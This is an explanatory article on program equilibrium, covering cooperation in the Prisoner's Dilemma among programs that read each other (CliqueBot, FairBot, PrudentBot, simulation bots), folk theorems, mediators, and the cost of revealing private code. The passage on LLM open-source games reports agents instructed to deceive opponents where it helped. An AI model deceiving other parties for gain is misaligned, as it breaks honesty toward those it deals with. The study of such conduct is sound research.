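# Program equilibrium and verifying commitments without revealing private information

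## What is a program game, and what would a player want to hide?

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. It applies when players let computer programs decide for them and each program can read the others before it acts. Two self-interested players can then cooperate in a single encounter where ordinary game theory predicts that both will refuse. But a program may contain information its owner has good reason to hide from the other players, so part of the subject belongs to cryptography, which offers ways to check a program without reading it.

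### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, interviews a game theorist who tells it with money instead. Two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3, and neither cares what the other earns. If both give, each goes home with 3. If both take, each has 1. If only one gives, the taker has 4 (its own dollar plus the gift) and the giver has nothing. Giving is the cooperative action, and taking counts as defection. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses the same payoffs, here with player 1's number first:

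| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 gets exactly 1 more by defecting whatever player 2 does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

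*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) lists two further arguments for defecting. Defection guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while cooperation may bring 0. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Repeating the game a known number of times does not help. Both players will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Repetition can sustain cooperation when neither player knows which round will be the last. Program equilibrium is interesting because it can sustain cooperation without repetition.

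This structure is common in situations other than police interrogations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example in which Bill and Rose each own a cap in the colour that the other wants. Each most wants to have both caps, so each does better by keeping their own whatever the other does, but both prefer a swap to no swap.

### Submitting programs instead of actions

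A program game starts from an ordinary game such as this one, the base game, and changes what the players choose.

1. Each player writes a program and submits it.
2. Each program receives the other program's source code as its input.
3. Each program runs and returns an action of the base game, here "cooperate" or "defect".
4. The players receive the payoffs that the base game assigns to those two actions.

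In symbols, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two programs. Program 1 returns $p_1(p_2)$, program 2 returns $p_2(p_1)$, and player $i$ receives

$$U_i(p_1,p_2)=u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\,p_2(p_1)\big),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff in the base game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game: a pair $(p_1^*,p_2^*)$ such that $U_1(p_1^*,p_2^*)\ge U_1(p_1,p_2^*)$ for every program $p_1$ that player 1 could have submitted, and likewise for player 2.

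The definition only works if every program eventually stops and returns an action. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) ensures this by using a programming language without loops, while Oesterheld also allows a program that never stops to count as a defector. An obvious way to use the other player's code is to run it, but if both programs do that, each waits forever for the other to finish.

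A program game differs from its base game because the programs can read each other in step 2. If they could not, submitting a program that defects would amount to defecting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a range of access from full to none. With no access, a program learns nothing about its opponent, so each player effectively chooses an action of the base game and the usual analysis applies. The paper treats full access as a strong assumption. For example, outsiders can often query a deployed AI model without seeing its internals. But the paper uses "program" broadly enough to include company bylaws and government constitutions, provided the other players can inspect them. Some papers, such as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), call program games "open-source games".

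### CliqueBot

The simplest program that achieves cooperation is a single rule:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect.

Later writers named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique of exact copies. It is an example of a conditional commitment, a binding rule that makes one player's action depend on what the other player has committed to. When two people each say "I will cooperate if you will", their promises are circular and don't determine whether either will cooperate. CliqueBot avoids this circularity by comparing the text of the two programs, which a computer can do without first working out what either player will decide.

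If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If player 2 switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so player 1's CliqueBot defects. Player 2 then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 3. The same is true for player 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's similarly short proof assumes nothing about the deviating program except that its text differs.

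The dominance argument assumes that the other player's action is fixed, but here that action depends on the program a player submits. If a player replaces CliqueBot with a program that always defects, their payoff would rise from 3 to 4 if the other program kept cooperating. But the other program switches to defection too, so the player gets 1, which is 2 less than they got with CliqueBot.

Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets the self-recognising program beside the two simplest ones, with the same payoffs:

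| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Always defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The table has two equilibria, since two players who both submit "always defect" still cannot gain by changing alone. A program game makes cooperation possible and does not force anyone into it. Still, among these three programs CliqueBot never does worse than "always defect", and it does better when it meets itself. Howard imagines a tournament with five copies of each, in which every program plays every other once. With the payoffs used here, a defector collects 1 from each of its nine games, or 9 in all. A CliqueBot collects 3 from each of its four twins and 1 from each of the five defectors, which makes 17. (Howard pays only 2 for mutual cooperation, so his own totals are 9 and 13.)

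A program cannot recognise copies of itself by storing its own full text, because that stored copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solves this by writing the program in two halves. The first half contains the instructions, and the second half repeats the first half in quotation marks. The instructions tell the program to check that the opponent's first half matches the quoted text, and that the opponent's second half is that same text in quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes both checks. Howard gives a working version in BASIC, an early programming language. Many later papers instead let each program read its own file, which changes none of the results.

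CliqueBot is fragile because a single extra space in one player's file makes the texts differ, and both programs then defect even though neither player intended harm. Researchers later developed programs that cooperate without being identical, largely to address this problem.

Several people found the idea independently. Preston McAfee described a self-recognising program and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard published his version in 1988, crediting Ken Binmore with the suggestion to study players who wear their own code on their foreheads. He learned of McAfee's article just as his own was going to print. Ariel Rubinstein covered the idea in a section of a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz supplied the name "program equilibrium" and a general definition in 2004. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*,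 credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it. That is fair to the published record, although McAfee's unpublished article came before Howard's.

### What the source code gives away

CliqueBot's source code contains nothing worth hiding, because it is one line long and works only if the other player already knows that line. A program that someone would actually use to trade, bargain or guard something contains much more. Its source code shows how it will act in the current game and also how it would act in games that its owner would rather not play.

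Threats are the clearest case of a player having something to hide. A program that refuses to give in to threats will receive fewer of them, because a threat that will fail is not worth making. But few owners would want their program to refuse when refusing means ruin and the demand is small. So a sensible program refuses when the threatened harm is below some threshold and gives in when it is above. The owner would want to keep this threshold but hide it, so that everyone believes the program always refuses.

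Some invented numbers show what the secret is worth. Let the threshold be 50 and the demand 10, and let a threat of size $s$ cost $s/10$ to prepare. A threatener who has read the code prepares a threat of 51 at a cost of 5.1, collects 10, and keeps 4.9. Another threatener knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 200, with every value equally likely. Its threat succeeds with probability $s/200$, so it can expect

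$$10\cdot\frac{s}{200}-\frac{s}{10}=-\frac{s}{20}.$$

That is negative for every threat size up to 200, and a bigger threat costs more than the demand could bring in, so the second threatener makes no threat. The program is the same in both cases, and the owner's only protection is that nobody has seen the number, which a single reading of the code would reveal.

Secrecy does not always prevent the threat. If a threat of size $s$ costs $s/40$ instead, a threatener who hasn't read the code does best to prepare one of size 200, which always works, and nets 5. Secrecy still reduces the threatener's gain, since one who had read the code would net about 8.7.

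The owner could avoid this problem by writing a program that really never gives in to threats, if it were willing to accept ruin when someone makes an enormous threat anyway, perhaps by misjudgement. Other parts of the code would still be sensitive. For example, any real program limits how long it computes before acting, and an opponent who knows the limit can construct a situation just complicated enough to push the program into a bad decision.

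The same problem arises whenever a program contains its owner's limits. A seller who can read the highest price a buyer's program will accept has no reason to ask for less. A state that lets inspectors examine its defences to prove it plans no attack may reveal where it is vulnerable. Game theorists call this kind of private information a player's type.

### Three separate questions

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs to know only whether the other program will cooperate with the player's own. Open source code reveals that yes-or-no answer along with everything else in the file. The program game assumes three things together, and separating them helps show how a player could reveal less.

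Comparing the programs' texts is enough to tell what CliqueBot will do. For programs in general, predicting behavior can be very hard even with the full text. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that it is undecidable whether two programs behave the same way, which means that no procedure gives the right answer for every pair.

A player could show a cooperative program and run a different one, or run the right program and then ignore the result. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer runs the submitted programs, which prevents the swap, but he notes that this computer need not be the authority that carries out the selected actions, such as making a payment.

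*What does the other side learn in checking?* With open source code the answer is everything, including the threshold of 50.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. A proof that a sealed program cooperates does not help the other player if the owner runs a different program. Even a guarantee that the owner runs exactly the file it submitted is no help to someone who cannot tell what the file does. A player can address both concerns by publishing a short, readable program and letting a neutral machine run it and carry out its choice, but doing so reveals the player's secrets.

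One substitute for open inspection is a mediator, a third party that receives messages or programs from the players and then recommends actions, takes them, or reports a result. Other substitutes come from cryptography and aim to require less trust in any one party. A cryptographic commitment seals a value so that the sender cannot change it and the receiver cannot read it until the sender opens it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true, such as that a sealed program meets a certain condition, without revealing anything else. Secure computation lets parties compute a result from their secret inputs and learn only that result. A buyer and a seller could use it to find out whether any price suits them both without either revealing their limit.

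## How can programs that read each other come to cooperate?

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that a C++ version and a Python version would defect against each other.

An owner could extend the rule with a list of acceptable programs, but someone would first have to check by hand that each one would cooperate back, and the list would omit any program that nobody thought of. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a program that could determine without such a list whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar program. The two main ways to do this are to search for a proof of what the opponent will do or to run the opponent and observe its output.

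### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot uses a proof:

> Search for a proof that the other program cooperates with this one. If there is one, cooperate; otherwise defect.

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs because one can encode a program's text as a number and its steps as arithmetic.

As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player facing FairBot gets 3 by submitting a program that provably cooperates with it, and at most 1 by submitting any other program. So if two FairBots cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium in which each player gets 3.

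Each program cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it is not obvious that they will cooperate. If both searches failed, both programs would defect, and that outcome looks consistent too. Critch reports that he got this question wrong at first, as did every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face it.

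The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "PA has a proof of $\varphi$". The theorem is:

$$\text{If PA proves } \Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\ \text{then PA proves } \varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove even the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if PA can prove it, then PA could prove the hypothesis itself.

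The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to its own provability. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, supplies a $\psi$ for which PA proves $\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi)$.

1. Suppose $\psi$ has a proof. Then $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$ has one too. PA can also check the proof of $\psi$, so $\Box\psi$ has a proof. Combining these gives a proof of $\varphi$. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box\varphi$.
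2. By assumption, PA proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. It therefore proves $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$.
3. That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so PA proves $\psi$.
4. Since $\psi$ has a proof, PA proves $\Box\psi$, and with line 2 it proves $\varphi$.

Take two FairBots, perhaps written by different people. Let $A$ be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and $B$ the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

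1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves $\Box A\rightarrow B$ and $\Box B\rightarrow A$.
2. If PA proves "$A$ and $B$", it proves each of them separately, so $\Box(A\wedge B)\rightarrow(\Box A\wedge\Box B)$.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together give $\Box(A\wedge B)\rightarrow(A\wedge B)$.
4. Löb's theorem, with $A\wedge B$ as $\varphi$, then says that PA proves $A\wedge B$.

So both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so an extra space, a comment or a different programming language makes no difference. The programs can even search for proofs from different axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough to support the argument.

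### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 where it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues count this as a defect and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with one more axiom, which states that PA is consistent (free of contradictions). PrudentBot needs this axiom even when its opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against "always defect" because it finds no proof that "always defect" cooperates. To prove that no such proof exists, PrudentBot has to assume that PA is consistent, and Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot can verify the second condition, and Löb's theorem then implies, as before, that the two programs cooperate.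 If PrudentBot used plain PA for both conditions, it could not cooperate with a copy of itself.

The payoffs to the row player are:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, but that doesn't make it the best program in general. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a "best" program for this setting. They also proved that PrudentBot's odd-looking test against a third program is necessary, because any program of this logical kind that considers only how the opponent treats it, and that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, must also cooperate with "always cooperate".

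### Proofs of limited length

No computer can run FairBot exactly as defined, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to $k$ characters and defects if none of them shows that the other program cooperates. Later papers call this program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Two DupocBots defect if $k$ is too small for any useful proof. Critch uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem to show that, for large enough $k$, their searches succeed and they cooperate. The theorem concerns a statement $p(k)$ about the number $k$, such as "two DupocBots with limit $k$ cooperate". Suppose the proof system can show, for all $k$, that $p(k)$ is true whenever $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters. Then $p(k)$ is true for every $k$ above some threshold.

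Critch extends this to different programs with different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, and must allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough.

The limit makes FairBot a real program but not a practical one. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and work out what each program does by proving theorems about it instead of running it. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the other program's output if that program is hard to interpret, like a large neural network.

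PrudentBot fares worse than FairBot when the length of proofs they can search is limited. It has to prove that another program's search fails, and that proof can be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that two bounded PrudentBots cooperate if this proof fits within the limit and defect if it doesn't. Nobody knows whether it fits, and showing that it does would settle an open question about how short a proof of consistency can be.

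### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. The argument from Löb's theorem works just as well for defection, so each program finds a proof that the other defects. They get 1 each, while two DupocBots with large limits cooperate and get 3 each.

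What happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot was an open problem that Critch, Dennis and Russell listed in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for a proof system that they specify in full, using a symmetry between the two programs:

1. Neither program mentions payoffs, so "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels to them. If one swaps the two labels throughout a valid proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length.
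2. Swapping the labels in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and vice versa.
3. So when the two meet, they must do opposite things. Either DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects, or the reverse.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, which leaves only the reverse.

DupocBot therefore gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0, whatever the limit $k$. The 2022 problem left the proof system unspecified. The new proof depends on axioms that treat the two labels alike, so it doesn't necessarily cover every proof system.

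Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. The checking matters because people make mistakes in this kind of reasoning. For example, a program called DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that DIMCID cooperates with "always cooperate", but Duclaux and colleagues prove that with a large enough limit it defects against every opponent. They also settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program against itself, and linked the other nine to the open question about consistency proofs.

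*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, also formalises such programs in Lean. It covers nine programs and 45 pairings, and an automated system built on language models reproved 40 of the 45 results from plain-language descriptions. Each of the two papers claims a first in formalising programs with bounded proof search.

### Running the opponent instead

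Simulation avoids all of this logic. To keep two programs from running each other forever, Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot adds a small chance of stopping:

> With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise run the other program with this one as its opponent, and do what it does.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Player 1's program cooperates outright one time in twenty. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which also cooperates outright one time in twenty and otherwise runs player 1's program again. The chance that this chain continues after $n$ runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. It can end only when a program cooperates outright, and each earlier run then copies the cooperation of the run it started, so player 1's program cooperates. Player 2's program does the same, so both players get 3.

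Let $E$ be the expected number of runs in one player's chain, including the run that starts it. There is always one run, and with probability $1-\varepsilon$ there is a further chain just like the first:

$$E=1+(1-\varepsilon)E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.05 that is 20 runs per player. Long chains are rare, with about a 0.6% chance of more than 100 runs.

To check that the pair is an equilibrium, let player 2 keep ε-grounded FairBot while player 1 tries any other program. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1's program cooperates against ε-grounded FairBot. Player 2's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies player 1's program, so it cooperates with probability

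$$q=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p.$$

With the payoffs used here, a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and gains 1 by defecting. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore

$$1-p+3q=1+3\varepsilon+(2-3\varepsilon)\,p.$$

If ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with $p$, so player 1 does best by always cooperating, which gives it 3. At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects would get only 1.15. At ε = 2/3, player 1 gets 3 whatever it does. Above 2/3, player 2's program cooperates so often regardless of what player 1 does that player 1 does better by defecting. So the pair is an equilibrium for any ε above 0 and up to 2/3, as Oesterheld states.

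Player 1 can't submit a program that cooperates in simulations and defects when the result counts, because the program receives the same input in both cases. Cooper and colleagues compare this to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Players in such a game can sustain cooperation because they never know whether they are in the last round. In the program game, the rounds happen inside the programs, and each player acts only once, by submitting a program.

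Unlike FairBot, the ε-grounded version loses a little to defectors. At ε = 0.05, its expected payoff against "always defect" is 0.95, while a program that defected would get 1. A smaller ε reduces the loss but requires more computation. At ε = 0.01, the loss is only 0.01, but the average number of runs is 100.

### Mixing the two approaches

Oesterheld proves that the programs still cooperate if one player submits FairBot and the other ε-grounded FairBot. Let $A$ be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If $A$ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. So PA proves $\Box A\rightarrow A$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $A$. FairBot finds that proof, and both programs cooperate.

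PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent provably defects against "always defect", but ε-grounded FairBot cooperates even with that program with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the requirement, so that the opponent must provably defect against "always defect" with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, or 0.95 in the running example, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates only with probability ε.

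With that adjustment, FairBot, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, and each pairing is an equilibrium. The same is true of CIMCIC, a variant of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. But CliqueBot defects against all of them, and they defect against it. Two owners who pick different programs from the compatible group can therefore cooperate without agreeing on anything beforehand, which was the purpose of replacing CliqueBot.

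### Which payoffs are possible?

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that programs can sustain. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, a result that describes all the payoffs players can reach in equilibrium. It depends on each player's minimax payoff, the payoff to which the other players can hold it if they do their worst and it responds as well as it can:

$$\underline{v}_i=\min_{s_{-i}}\ \max_{a_i}\ u_i(a_i,s_{-i}).$$

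Here $a_i$ is player $i$'s action and $s_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies, which may be random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 hurts player 1 most by defecting. Player 1's best response is also to defect, so its minimax payoff is 1.

As Cooper and colleagues state the theorem, a combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and it gives every player at least its minimax payoff.

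The programs behind this theorem work like CliqueBot. Each program checks whether the others have submitted the agreed text and, if they have, plays its agreed part. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff. In a 2010 article, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved another folk theorem, for conditional commitments.

 Both theorems assume that every player knows the payoffs.

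The theorem allows very uneven results. If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates a third of the time, player 1 expects $1-\tfrac13+3=3\tfrac23$ and player 2 expects exactly 1. Player 2 gains nothing by switching programs, since player 1's program would defect against any other text, leaving player 2 with at most 1. Players who can read each other's programs can therefore enforce a deal, but they still have to agree on which one.

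Cooper and colleagues asked how many of these outcomes simulation can reach. With three players, each run of the original ε-grounded program has two opponents to simulate. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the runs multiply instead of dying out. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. A program at depth 0 acts without running anything, and a program at a greater depth runs all the programs at smaller depths and responds to what they did. With this shared randomness, simulation can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax.

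Without shared randomness, programs that simulate each other can't always sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Any two pirates can enforce an even split of 9 each by both hiring a lawyer, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. Each pirate's minimax payoff is at most 9, so the folk theorem allows 10 each, but these programs can't sustain that split without shared randomness.

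If one pirate submits a program that defects at random three times in four, the other two each simulate it with their own random numbers. Each therefore detects the defection only three times in four, and they often fail to hire lawyers together. The deviating pirate expects at least 10.65 however the other two respond, so 10 each is not an equilibrium for these programs. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared randomness, simulation in general falls short of the full folk theorem. Exactly which payoffs it can reach is still an open question.

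The Prisoner's Dilemma used here doesn't have this problem, because each player's payoff is the sum of separate parts, 1 for its own defection and 3 for the other's cooperation. Cooper and colleagues show that in games of this form, simulation can reach all payoffs strictly above the minimax payoffs, even without shared randomness.

### Tests with populations and language models

If cooperation is an equilibrium, it is stable once players reach it, but they might not reach it. Duclaux and colleagues studied this by simulating populations of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, "always cooperate" and "always defect", in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Their payoffs were each 1 lower than those used here, which doesn't affect the result. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation, though the surviving programs varied. DupocBot was the only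 program used in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chose it with probability at least 1/9.

These results depend on the choice of programs and on the assumption made about the unresolved pairings. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. When Duclaux and colleagues made the opposite assumption about the unresolved pairings, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs did. They took some of their programs from a competition in which programs could see each other's source code. Alex Mennen posted the results of that competition on the forum LessWrong in 2013.

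Language models can read and write programs without formal proofs, which makes a different kind of test possible. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first checked whether models can predict what a program will do. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code. It still scored 84.2% when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising familiar names. Models did worse on programs that act at random. Models have improved since 2025, but an error rate of this size would matter to a player who risks getting 0 each time it wrongly predicts cooperation.

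Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, the agents submitted new programs, which played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing its next program, an agent could read its opponent's last one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times, and also ran a second game in which players move around a grid collecting coins.

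The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulated population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could form a stable majority. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

This is limited evidence for program equilibrium because the experiment doesn't separate cooperation that comes from reading programs from cooperation that comes from repetition. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat needs only a record of past rounds, not source code. A one-shot base game would better separate the two sources of cooperation. In an earlier study by Hutter, which the paper cites, agents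 trained by trial and error could see each other's policies and still failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposed using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. It credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with being first but, unlike their work, improves the programs through written feedback instead of relying on prompts alone.

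### What each program needs to see

The programs differ in how much access they need to their opponent:

| Program | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The opponent's exact text |
| FairBot, DupocBot | A proof that the opponent cooperates with it, which it finds by reasoning from the text |
| PrudentBot | The same, and a proof that the opponent defects against "always defect" |
| ε-grounded FairBot | The ability to run the opponent against itself |
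| Simulation with shared randomness | The ability to run every opponent and control the random numbers it receives |

FairBot reads all of its opponent's code, but its decision depends only on whether a proof exists. The ε-grounded version doesn't need to read the code, so it works equally well if the code is unreadable.

Letting others run a program can still expose its owner's secrets. For example, the program from the previous section gives in to threats above a threshold of 50. Someone who could run it against invented opponents would start with a threat of 100, see that it gives in, try 50, and keep halving the range. If the threshold is a whole number between 0 and 200, eight runs are enough to find it. The ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent only against FairBot itself, but a player with a working copy of the other program can run it against anything.

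## What does a mediator that runs the programs add?

If a mediator keeps the programs, no player gets a working copy of another's program to probe for secrets. But a mediator can bring about cooperation without receiving any programs, and that simpler case shows how much the programs contribute.

### Handing over the move

In a 2009 article, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player may let a mediator choose its action. The players know the mediator's plan in advance. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable plan is:

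- If both players delegate, cooperate for both.
- If only one delegates, defect for that one.

A player who doesn't delegate cooperates or defects on its own, as before. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating beats cooperating by at least 1 in every column. It beats defecting by 2 if the other player delegates and otherwise ties. So delegating is weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than another choice and sometimes does better.

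The payoffs are the same as in the CliqueBot table, with "delegate" replacing CliqueBot, but the mediator checks who has delegated instead of comparing texts. The result is stronger here because the players have only three options. In the full program game, an opponent could submit a program that cooperates with everyone except CliqueBot, against which "always defect" does better than CliqueBot. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as with CliqueBot, but a player who expects defection does no worse by delegating.

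*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives Monderer and Tennenholtz's general definition. Each player $i$ has a finite set $M_i$ of messages that it may send, and sending one counts as delegating. For every possible group $C$ of delegating players, the mediator has a rule

$$c_C: M_C\rightarrow\Delta(A_C),$$

which turns the group's messages into a probability distribution over the group's joint actions. A mediated equilibrium is a plan under which nobody gains by staying out when everyone else delegates. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that in symmetric games such a plan always exists for the highest total payoff, which is 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They were mainly interested in plans that also withstand groups of players who leave together. The plan above passes that test, since no pair of actions gives both players more than 3.

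The word "joint" in the definition matters once there are more than two players. The three pirates of the previous section couldn't sustain an even split because two of them often failed to hire lawyers together. With a mediator, if one pirate stays out, the mediator hires a lawyer for each of the other two, so the pirate who stayed out gets at most 9.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) also lets a mediator respond to the actions of players who don't delegate. Suppose the mediator cooperates for a lone delegator whenever the other player cooperates, much as FairBot would. Both players delegating is still an equilibrium, but delegating is no longer weakly dominant, because it yields 3 against a cooperator while defecting yields 4. The harsher plan keeps delegating weakly dominant by defecting against cooperators who don't delegate.

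### Why a recommendation is not enough

Most mediators in game theory have less power than one that runs the programs, because they only give advice. Robert Aumann introduced the standard version, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow the advice, given that the others follow theirs.

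Suppose two drivers reach a crossing with a traffic light. For each driver, going while the other waits is worth 2, waiting while the other goes is worth 1, both waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −10. If the light picks at random which driver goes, each has an expected payoff of 1.5. A driver with a red light would crash by going, and a driver with a green light would give up 2 by waiting, so both obey without police. Without the light, if both drivers go with the same probability, that probability is 2/13 in equilibrium and each driver's expected payoff is only about 0.15.

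In the Prisoner's Dilemma this fails. Let $\mu(C,a)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends cooperation to player 1 and action $a$ to player 2. Player 1 will follow a recommendation to cooperate only if

$$\sum_{a}\mu(C,a)\,\big[u_1(C,a)-u_1(D,a)\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

The bracket is 3 − 4 when player 2 cooperates and 0 − 1 when player 2 defects, so it is −1 either way. The sum is therefore minus the probability that the mediator recommends cooperation to player 1, and the condition holds only if that probability is zero. The same argument applies to player 2. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore the one in which the mediator always tells both players to defect, which they would do without a mediator.

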